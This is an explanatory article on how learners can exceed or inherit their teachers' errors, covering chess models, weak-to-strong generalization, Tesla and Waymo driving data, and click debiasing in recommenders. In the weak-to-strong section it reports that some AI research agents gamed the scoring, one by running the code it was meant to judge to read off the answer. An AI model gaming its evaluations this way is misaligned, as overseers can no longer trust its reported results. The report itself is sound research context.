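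DAgger can bring a student up to its teacher's level, but no further. It also requires more of the teacher than ordinary demonstration does, since the teacher must know the right action in situations that a competent person would have avoided.

### Taking the most common choice

The easiest way for a student to do better than its teachers is to change how often it takes each action. Suppose a question has five possible answers, 60% of teachers give the right one, and the other 40% are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. A student that samples answers in the same proportions will be right 60% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer will always be right.

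Language models have a setting, called temperature, that moves between these two. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. In this example, the student is right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% at 0.5 and 99.7% at 0.25. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote pooled across similar situations.

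Like any majority vote, taking the most common answer fails when most teachers make the same error. If 60% of teachers give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, a student that samples from their answers is right 40% of the time, while a student that takes the most common answer is never right. In the stop-sign example, a car that sampled from its teachers' behavior would stop at one sign in 200 rather than none.

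Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They used about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks were given only the text of the moves and the result, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its lower levels.

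| Highest-rated player in the training games | Network's rating at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its teachers |

By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 takes about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably and then blunder, but their blunders differ, so the most common move is usually not a blunder.

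Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve because its teachers' errors were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. The stronger groups' moves were indeed less varied in positions that came up often enough to compare. However, this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a network of this size can't get much beyond 1500 without seeing the board.

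In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of scattered errors more directly. They created simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a world of fictional people and places. Each expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and these false beliefs were drawn separately for each expert. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The right answer was well short of a majority among the experts, but still more common than any one wrong answer.

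Abreu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to supply the example. Suppose 90 people share a misconception about a drug and ten pharmacists know better. If everyone writes about the drug once, false statements outnumber true ones 90 to 10. If each pharmacist writes about it 20 times, true statements outnumber false ones 200 to 90. In their experiment, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could produce an almost perfect model if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew. As before, each expert's false beliefs were separate from the others', so the experiment is better evidence that specialists are valuable than that they can outweigh a widely shared misconception.

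Specialists are less help when the data come from users, because users don't limit themselves to what they do well. Every driver goes through junctions, for example, including those who do it badly. Chatbot ratings may even come mostly from people who know little about the subject, because people tend to ask about things they don't know and then rate the answers.

A student can also combine what different teachers know to answer new questions that none of them could. If one expert writes that Ann's mother is Beth and another writes that Beth was born in Oslo, a student can work out where Ann's mother was born. On questions like this, Abreu and colleagues' model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% of the time when it could write out the intermediate step.

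### Learning from rankings

Averaging removes the teachers' scattered mistakes, but the student still learns to do what most of them do. The student can do better if the developer records which demonstrations were better than others. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that uses recordings of a task ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward model to give the better recording of each pair a higher total score, then uses reinforcement learning to train the student to score as highly as possible. On several Atari games and simulated robots, the student often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

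Suppose three novices drive a lap in 100, 90 and 80 seconds, and the faster ones brake later. A student that imitates all three would take about 90 seconds. A reward model fitted to the ranking of their laps may score later braking higher, and a student trained on that model can brake later than any of the three. It might finish in 70 seconds, or it might crash, since the recordings don't show the latest point at which braking is still safe.

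Brown and colleagues report that T-REX tolerates random errors in the ranking of recordings, and that it also works on recordings of a learner gradually improving, with later attempts ranked as better. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removes the need for a person to rank the recordings. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, mixes more and more random actions into the clone's behavior, and ranks the results by the amount of randomness, assuming that more randomness means worse performance.

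That assumption is reasonable for a demonstrator who is competent but clumsy. It fails when the demonstrator is consistently wrong. If a driver rolls through every stop sign, noisier clones of that driver will drive worse overall but will occasionally stop. The reward model could then learn that stopping at the signs is bad.

Like T-REX, RLHF relies on people often being able to recognize a better performance than they could give. In both methods, a shared preference for the wrong thing can push the learner further in that direction than any example in the data. If the people who compare answers favor confident ones, the learner may give answers that are more overconfident than any that those people saw.

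### An outside measure of success

A ranking still comes from people, or from an assumption about them. Some tasks have a measure of success that doesn't depend on the teachers. For example, a chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and code passes or fails its tests. Reinforcement learning can train directly on such results. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, far surpassed the best earlier programs. Their own networks learned only by copying people, and reached a rating of no more than about 1500.

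Even with an outside measure of success, a learner can still need teachers. When Li and colleagues trained their smaller model by reinforcement learning on test results, its success rate rose only from 11.2% to 11.6%. The method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. A weak model fails most problems, so it needs demonstrations to get started. The comparison with copying is not quite fair, because reinforcement learning used only 293 training problems and copying used over 2,000.

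Developers can also use an outside measure to choose which demonstrations to copy. If a teacher solves 30% of problems, the developer can train the student on only those solutions. The plain copying in Li and colleagues' comparison already included this step, since they kept only the teacher's attempts that passed the tests.

The measure of success must match the goal. Winning is exactly what a chess player wants, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. For much of what users teach, such as whether an answer was kind or an evening of videos was well spent, developers have little evidence except people's reactions.

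### Students that already know more than their teachers

The remaining premise is that the student knows only what these teachers' behavior shows. This is rarely true of a modern chatbot, which has read a large share of the internet before it sees its first rating. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether such a student can look past its teacher's mistakes. They worked at OpenAI and were interested in how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, so they had small models teach large ones:

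1. They trained a small model on correct labels, and then had it label new examples. These labels contained its mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

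If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the large model. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same design and measure.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every comparison, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training |
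|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive | More than 20%, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The students copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the mistakes. With unlimited data, they would have copied every error and done no better than their teachers. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but a developer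 needs correct labels to find that point.

Burns and colleagues had more success by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the teacher's label. On the language tasks, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher taught the strongest student, GPT-4. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 taught this way by a GPT-2-level model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

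The weakest result was for reward models, the setting closest to how companies train chatbots. Human teachers may also be a harder case than small models. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model may be very good at representing human behavior, which would make human errors easy to imitate. In their experiments, larger students were less likely to repeat the small models' mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes were odd and hard to predict, unlike popular misconceptions.

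Those models are now several generations old, and by 2026 the figure for preferences had improved greatly, at least on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

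One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, shows how a student's prior knowledge can help. It asked the untrained student which of two answers was better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimated how the teacher's error rate varied across examples, for instance with how confident the teacher was and whether the student agreed. From these estimates it calculated the probability that each label was right, trained the student on those probabilities, and repeated this with the improved student. The method therefore avoids simple label correction's assumption that a teacher's error rates are constant.

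The 97% should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels, and so could keep whatever happened to work on that data. Some agents also cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on a coding task, one agent ran the code it was supposed to be judging and read off the answer. The researchers disqualified such entries. Trying the methods on other tasks is a better test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human result, but the second best made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which is within the margin of error.

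The agents found their methods by trying many and comparing the scores, which required correct labels. A developer can't run this search when people are the weak teachers and nobody knows the right answers, so the developer has to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it carries over.

Prior knowledge can also produce new mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks at cases where the weak teacher is uncertain and the strong student is confidently wrong. The variance of the strong model's predictions was the quantity most closely associated with these failures, among those the researchers compared. A developer who checked only for mistakes inherited from the teacher would miss these failures.

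### What sets the limit

The teachers' average skill limits a student only if it samples from their choices. If the student instead picks their most common choice, the spread of their errors matters more. Such a student can be right every time even if each teacher is right only 30% of the time, as long as no single mistake is as common as the right answer. But if each teacher is right 45% of the time and they all make the same mistake the rest of the time, the student will always be wrong.

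A learner is also limited by the situations its teachers have been in. A thousand excellent drivers who never skid can't teach a car to recover from a skid, and averaging their behavior doesn't change that. Developers can often fix this by collecting corrections in the situations the learner gets into, if somebody knows what to do there.

An error that most teachers share is the hardest to overcome, because adding teachers or situations, or lowering the temperature, leaves it in place or makes it worse. The correction has to come from another source. The student's prior knowledge may correct the error, but that knowledge comes largely from things people wrote, where a misconception common among users is probably common too. An independent check is more reliable where one exists, such as the traffic law behind Tesla's special training on stop signs.

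## Typical and correct conduct: cars that learn from their drivers

Typical, lawful and safe driving are separate standards, and any two can conflict. At an empty junction with a stop sign, most drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and carry on, although the law requires a complete stop. How dangerous this is depends on what they could have missed, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. A driver who goes through a green light without glancing at the side road obeys the law but takes a small risk. Crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room may break the law and make the road safer.

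Behavior cloning teaches a car typical driving, because that is what the recordings show, so the car drives only as lawfully and safely as its teachers usually do. It still learns much of correct driving this way, since nearly everyone keeps to the correct side of the road and brakes for pedestrians. Elluswamy has presented learning from people as an advantage, writing that when Tesla trains on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value" (quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). But at stop signs, most drivers value saving a few seconds over stopping fully. A developer who wants full stops has to select the recordings or add another source of instruction.

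### The 2022 recall

For years Tesla used neural networks mainly to recognize objects such as lane markings, vehicles and traffic lights, while engineers wrote the rules for how the car responded to them. Kothari reports that, according to Musk, version 11 of the software had over 300,000 lines of code and version 12, the one in his live stream, had almost none of that code.

Tesla's best-known rolling stops came from written rules. In October 2020 the company added a feature to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The engineers allowed this only under certain conditions, including that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less and that the car had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration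 (NHTSA), raised the matter with Tesla, and in early 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars through a software update that switched the feature off. Tesla said it knew of no crashes connected with the feature.

The engineers programmed this behavior explicitly, perhaps with drivers' habits in mind, and the cars did not learn it from recordings of drivers. The engineers could therefore delete it. The car in Musk's live stream had no such feature to switch off, so Tesla had to change the network's training data.

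### How Tesla chooses its training clips

Fleet learning means finding useful moments in customers' driving, training on them and sending the result back to the cars. Tesla does this roughly as follows.

1. **Triggers choose clips.** Software in the car watches for events that engineers have asked for and saves a short video when one occurs. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a conference in 2021 that one project had used 221 triggers. They included hard braking on a highway and disagreements between the radar and the cameras.
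2. **Shadow mode tests a new network.** The network runs in the background on customers' cars without controlling anything, and the car reports moments when its predictions were wrong. In 2019 Karpathy gave the example of predicting that a car in the next lane is about to cut in. A few seconds later the video shows whether it did, so nobody has to label the clip.
3. **Takeovers supply corrections.** When a driver brakes or steers while the software is in control, the car can save the seconds before and after.
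4. **People grade and annotate clips.** Employees mark good and bad driving and pass serious problems to engineers.
5. **Tesla trains the network and releases it,** and the new version's mistakes set off the next round of triggers.

Shadow mode works well for predicting cut-ins, because what the other car does shows whether the prediction was right. It works less well for conduct. If the network predicts a full stop at every stop sign and 199 out of 200 drivers roll through, 199 of its predictions are counted as wrong. An engineer who measured progress by agreement with drivers would be training the car to roll through stop signs.

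The grading is meant to prevent this. The blogger Philip Greenspun quotes a passage about it from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). By early 2023 the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, assessed the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Isaacson asks whether a network trained on human driving would be only as good as the average driver. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, answered that it wouldn't, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well".

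Shroff's answer is sound but incomplete. A system that copies only the best tenth of what its teachers do can drive better than any of them does on an ordinary day. But this depends on whether the graders recognize good driving and what standard they apply. Five stars is a passenger's rating for a smooth, unhurried ride. Few passengers would take off a star for a gentle roll through an empty junction, and some might take one off for a dead stop with nobody around. A grader could therefore follow Musk's instruction and still pass thousands of illegal rolling stops.

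Strict grading also makes it harder to collect enough clips. According to Isaacson, the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and it became really good after a million and a half. Musk said during the live stream that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Tesla therefore needs many good clips, which are easy to find for lane keeping but hard to find for anything drivers rarely do properly.

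Some drivers' clips have also received priority over others'. Electrek (2024) relays a Business Insider report in which three current and former workers described "VIP" queues for data from drivers who were likely to share their experiences online. Some employees said these drivers push the system to its limits, which makes their clips useful. That is a reasonable basis for selection, since more clips of an empty highway would add little. But prioritizing their clips also tunes the software to the roads those drivers use, so their videos may show it performing better than it does for the average owner.

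### Why a good filter can still select mostly rolling stops

Suppose Tesla collects a million clips of drivers at stop signs and Elluswamy's figure holds, so that 0.5% of them, or 5,000, show a full stop. The other 995,000 show a rolling stop. Now suppose the graders keep every full stop and wrongly pass only 1% of the rest. They let through 9,950 rolling stops, which make up two thirds of the selected clips. In general, if a share $b$ of clips is good, and the graders keep a share $k$ of the good clips and a share $f$ of the bad ones, the bad share of what they select is

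$$\frac{f(1-b)}{kb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.995}{1 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.995} \approx 0.67$$

The filter has raised the share of full stops from 0.5% to 33%, but a network that takes the most common action still makes rolling stops. Full stops become the majority only if the graders wrongly pass fewer than about one rolling stop in 200. For 95% of the selected clips to be correct, the graders can pass only about one rolling stop in 3,800. The same graders would do very well on a task that drivers usually get right. If 95% of clips showed good driving, a 1% error rate would leave about one bad clip in every 1,900 selected.

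A second, independent check with the same error rate would cut the 9,950 rolling stops to about 100, or 2% of the selected clips. But if both checks miss the same rolling stops because a car at two miles per hour looks stationary on video, the second would remove none of them.

A program can check whether a driver stopped at a stop sign better than a person can by eye. The law sets an exact standard, a full stop before the line, and the car records its own speed, so the program can find the clips that meet it. The car has no such instrument for most of what graders judge, such as whether a driver left a cyclist enough room.

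A developer can also choose the teachers instead of the clips. For its European software, Tesla employs trained operators to drive by hand and calls the resulting data "Golden Manual". Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, reports about two million miles of it. The file also reports tests on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. A test counted as a failure if the trained driver on board had to take over to keep the car safe or legal. The software passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%. That is far better than the drivers did in Elluswamy's data, so some combination of selection and special training evidently works. But it is the second-lowest pass rate among 24 kinds of test, just above the rate for keeping out of bus lanes. The file does not give the reasons for the failures, so they may include missed signs as well as rolling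 stops. The true rate of full stops may also be lower than 92.9%, because a driver has only a moment to notice that the car is not going to stop completely.

### What a takeover means

Drivers take over from the software for several reasons, and the record of steering and pedals is often the same for all of them. A takeover that looks like a clear correction may therefore not mean that the driver thought the software was doing badly.

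Developers most want to know when drivers take over because of danger. During the live stream, Musk took over when the car was about to run a red light. Former Tesla labelers have described clips in which drivers grabbed control at the last second because the software had failed to recognize pedestrians in a crosswalk.

Other drivers are impatient. One owner who commented on Greenspun's post said the software often drove "like a nearsighted 75 year old". He took over at left turns across traffic because his car accelerates quickly and he knew he could get through gaps that the software would not attempt. He also took over when the car was about to turn right at a red light where a sign forbade it. Some of his corrections were toward more aggressive driving and others toward obeying the law, and the pedal record does not show which were which.

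A driver may also take over to go somewhere else. In Belgium in July 2026, a driver using FSD decided to leave a roundabout earlier than the software intended, took the wheel and hit a stationary car. The Flemish mobility minister said the accident could not be attributed to the software, according to Basenor's *Belgium's FSD Accident Wasn't FSD's Fault*. If Tesla had treated this takeover as a correction, it would have taught the software to avoid a good route and copy a maneuver that ended in a collision.

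Even a driver who sincerely takes over for safety is reacting to what they expect the software to do. A nervous driver, for example, brakes before the car has had a chance to. To find out whether the takeover was needed, a developer can simulate what the software would have done in the next few seconds. Asking the driver also helps, and since 2023 Tesla has let drivers record a voice message after taking over.

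A lack of correction is just as hard to interpret. An owner who always rolls through stop signs won't correct a car that does the same. If the car stops fully and someone behind honks, the owner may press the accelerator. A car that learns only from these corrections will therefore tend to learn to roll through stop signs.

### Speeding

In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation, carried by Carrier Management, based on interviews with nine former Tesla labelers and a former self-driving engineer. Five of them said clips regularly showed the software speeding and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called Mad Max. Another reported a car going 60 miles per hour in a 25 mile-per-hour zone. Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions.

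Reuters did not see the footage. Labelers see only the clips they are assigned, so they can't say how common a fault is. Their accounts are good evidence that the software speeds and that Tesla knew, but weak evidence of how often it speeds.

They are weaker still as evidence that it learned to speed from its owners. In the United States the driving modes run from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), and a driver who selects Mad Max has asked for aggressive driving. In Europe Tesla has instead offered a "Speed Offset", which lets the driver set a margin above the limit, and a function that adjusts the maximum speed to the traffic. The car may also speed because it misreads the limit. A Belgian safety group found that the system often does this, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of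 Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). A car that takes a 25 zone for a 60 zone might do 60 without having learned to speed from anyone. An engineer could separate these causes by driving the same road in the mildest mode and checking which limit the car had detected. If it had read the sign correctly and still went too fast, imitation would be the most likely cause.

Tesla acknowledges and defends part of the speeding. The Article 39 file describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and includes a request that European regulators let the car exceed the detected limit where the surrounding traffic does. To support this, Tesla examined 708 random moments when its European test cars were over the limit with another vehicle nearby. In 98% of the 680 moments left after it excluded low speeds, the car was going no faster than the median of the traffic around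 it. This shows that the software speeds no more than nearby drivers do, but not how it behaves on an empty road, because Tesla included only moments with other traffic.

One argument for matching the speed of traffic is that a car much slower than everyone else creates hazards. The Swedish Transport Administration opposed this practice in an April 2026 letter, writing that letting automated systems systematically exceed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. The Swedish argument gets stronger as these cars become common. If most cars match the traffic, they are largely copying one another rather than a speed that people chose, and nothing brings the speed back down.

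The dispute has since narrowed. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the software may exceed European speed limits, from a maximum of 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the ceiling falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Tesla could make this change with a setting, without retraining the network to remove habits learned from drivers. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026).

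### Red lights, school zones and fog

In October 2025, NHTSA opened case PE25012, covering an estimated 2.9 million Teslas, as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before the fuller engineering analysis that can lead to a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The two main complaints are that cars ran red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and four media reports by December. Tesla then asked for more time, partly because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers to February 23, 2026. Reuters listed the case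 among NHTSA's active investigations that May.

Imitation is a poor explanation for most of these reports. People do run red lights, but they seldom stop at one and then drive into cross traffic, as some of the Teslas apparently did. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a cause specific to that place, such as signals that are hard for the cameras to tell apart. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. Imitation could still contribute indirectly. A network that copies drivers may learn to start when the car in the next lane starts, since in the recordings that usually coincides with a green light. It would then have learned the wrong cue from drivers who behaved correctly.

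The school-zone case, DP26010, fits imitation better, though the evidence is thin. A petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened the file on October 9, lists four incidents and no crashes, and links to three videos as supporting evidence. The agency has not yet opened a defect investigation. Under the 120-day rule, it must grant or deny the petition by about January 21, 2027, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). Human drivers also speed past schools, as many parents will recognize. A robotaxi has no owner at the wheel to choose the Mad Max setting, although Tesla chooses settings of its own. But a school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or when a light flashes, so the car may have missed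 it. The software passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests in Tesla's European testing, which suggests that it can obey these limits when it detects them.

A separate NHTSA case, which the agency upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026, concerns crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility. The fault here is clearly in perception. NHTSA (2026) reports that in crashes it found in Tesla's responses, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Better teachers would not have helped, because a network can't copy a driver's response to a car it doesn't detect.

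The rolling stop in the 2023 live stream is the most likely of these faults to have come from imitation, since nearly all drivers do it and the software had no written rule to do so.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's broader answer to its critics is that its cars crash less. In its European file, the company compares Teslas under FSD with manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic braking switched on. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent under FSD, depending on the type of road. RDW, which approved the system for the Netherlands after more than a year and a half of testing, also states in its explanation of the approval that correct use contributes to road safety.

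These figures measure safety, and a car can be safer than its owner while breaking the speed limit. They also measure the software together with a driver who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Tesla warns that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may choose easier conditions for the software. Its better-known claim, that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver, rested partly on comparing crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with a national count of crashes that needed a tow truck. When a University of Michigan researcher used the same kind of crash for both in an analysis for Reuters, the factor fell to about three, before other corrections.

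### Waymo: imitation plus a penalty for crashing

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, has tested what copying alone can achieve. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving network on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They combined behavior cloning with reinforcement learning in a simulator, looking for the weights θ that make this sum as large as possible:

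$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulator}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The right-hand term is ordinary behavior cloning, weighted by λ. The left-hand term is the reward the car collects when it drives by itself in the simulator, with penalties for hitting things or leaving the road. Driving in the simulator exposes the car to the results of its own small errors, which would build up under cloning alone. Cloning keeps it driving like a person, since a car trained only to avoid collisions might never pull out of a side street.

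Imitation alone did fine on easy scenes, which the recordings covered well, but the combined method reduced failures by more than 38% on the hardest ones. Results on a real street might differ, because other road users in the simulator only replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car.

The reward in this experiment has no term for stop signs or speed limits. A car trained this way on typical drivers could still roll through every stop sign, as long as it hit nothing. The method moves the car from typical driving toward safe driving. A developer who also wants lawful driving has to add a penalty for breaking the law, which is easy to write for a stop sign but much harder for a rule such as "yield when necessary".

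Waymo has since extended both halves. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved steadily as they trained larger models on more data. They also found that a car can learn from the movements of other vehicles its sensors observe, so passing drivers can teach a Waymo car even if they have never bought one. In a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo described a separate "critic" model that searches its driverless trips for poor driving. The company then uses those cases to produce better examples for training.

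These additions have not made the cars fully lawful either. Claims Journal notes that NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into Waymo cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board followed some months later. Reuters's sources described the same fault in Teslas. Because the two companies use such different methods, imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

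### comma.ai: volunteers as teachers

The American company comma.ai relies more openly on its users. It sells a small camera device that owners fit to an ordinary car and that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. By default, openpilot uploads recordings of its users' driving, which the company uses to train later versions, but users can turn this off. Most users have installed the device themselves and know what it is for, so they are closer to volunteers than Tesla's customers are.

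*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai trains a driving network on this material without written driving rules or separate instruction in traffic law. A second network generates the video the camera would have recorded if the car had drifted off course. This network also has access to where the human driver ended up a few seconds later, so it can supply a path back. The driving network is thereby trained to recover from errors that the volunteers never made.

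openpilot's "Experimental mode" hands the accelerator and brake to the network, which drives at the speed it predicts a human would choose and also stops for red lights and stop signs. The speed the owner has set acts only as an upper bound. An owner who sets it at the legal limit gets typical driving below that limit, whatever the volunteers did above it. No equivalent setting exists for stop signs, so there the car depends on how fully the volunteers stopped.

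## What people click and what they want: recommender systems

No rule defines the right article for a reader, so developers of recommender systems mostly infer it from what readers do. This behavior shows a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices suggest they favor, assuming people choose what they want. A considered preference is what the person endorses on reflection.

Suppose a reader taps a headline about a former child star, scrolls through all 30 photographs and then wishes they hadn't. The log records a click, a finished article and ten minutes of attention, as it would for someone who finished a long investigation and was glad to have read it. Regret alone doesn't prove that the reader clicked on something they didn't want, since a person can find a war report upsetting and still want to know about the war. A better test is whether the reader, in hindsight, would want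 the system to suggest more articles like the one about the child star; if not, the click is misleading training data.

Clicks also depend on something much simpler than regret, which is whether the reader saw the item at all.

### Position bias and inverse propensity weighting

Items near the top of a list get more clicks partly because more people see them. This is position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for it with a simple model of a click:

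$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen at this position}) \times P(\text{click if seen})$$

The first factor is the item's propensity, and the second is its relevance. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity, so a click on an item that few people saw counts for more. Here are two items on a page with 1,000 visitors:

| | Item A, near the top | Item B, further down |
|---|---|---|
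| Visitors who see it | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| Visitors who click it | 80 (8%) | 40 (4%) |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 200 |
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Item B got half the clicks but is twice as relevant. The weighted clicks estimate how many visitors would have clicked if all 1,000 had seen the item.

To train a ranking, Joachims and colleagues look for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

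$$\sum_{\text{clicks}} \frac{\text{position of the clicked item in the new ranking}}{\text{propensity of its position in the old ranking}}$$

A ranking does well if it puts clicked items near the top, especially those that people clicked despite a poor position.

The developer still has to estimate the propensities. Joachims and colleagues estimate them by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen lower one for some searches. The same result then appears in both positions, so any difference in its click rate comes from the position. If 10% of users click it at the top and 2.5% click it in tenth place, users are a quarter as likely to look at tenth place as at the top. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

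On a live search engine for scientific articles, the method beat the hand-tuned ranking using seven days of swaps and 21 days of clicks. In simulations, a ranking trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data. A ranking trained on corrected clicks came close to one trained on complete expert judgments, even though about a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results. Like random label flips, these mistaken clicks don't change which candidate rankings score better than others, as long as people are more likely to click a relevant item they see than an irrelevant one.

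The correction cannot help an item that nobody saw, because there are no clicks to weight. If one visitor in a thousand saw an item, each click on it counts a thousand times, so a few accidental clicks can send it to the top. Developers therefore often cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

The propensity estimates can also be wrong. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that estimates from real click logs can be inaccurate because the logs mix position bias with invalid clicks and deliberate attacks. It used fixed weights instead, rising from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. Weighting also magnifies the effect of bought clicks on low-ranked items.

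People trust the system's order and may click the top result because it is at the top. The simple model omits this effect because it assumes that position affects only whether people see an item. Joachims and colleagues note that a developer can add the effect to the model, but then has to estimate it as well.

Relevance here means the chance that someone who sees an item will click on it. The correction gives a more accurate estimate of how many people will click on the child star's photographs, but it doesn't measure how many will regret it.

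### How a recommender narrows what it can learn

In a recommender, the feedback loop can turn early luck into a lasting lead. Suppose two articles are equally good, and each gets a click from 10% of the people who see it. In an early trial, 100 people see both, and by luck 12 click the first and 8 the second. The system then puts the first article at the top, where 80% of visitors see it, and the second lower down, where 20% see it. The next 1,000 visitors click the first article 80 times and the second 20 times, which seems to confirm the early lead.

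Weighting fixes this, because each article then has 100 weighted clicks from the later visitors. But if the system had stopped showing the second article, its count would have stayed at 8, and the developer could not have used any formula to discover that it was just as good. The developer would have to make the system explore by sometimes showing items that are predicted to do badly. Users would get some worse suggestions as a result.

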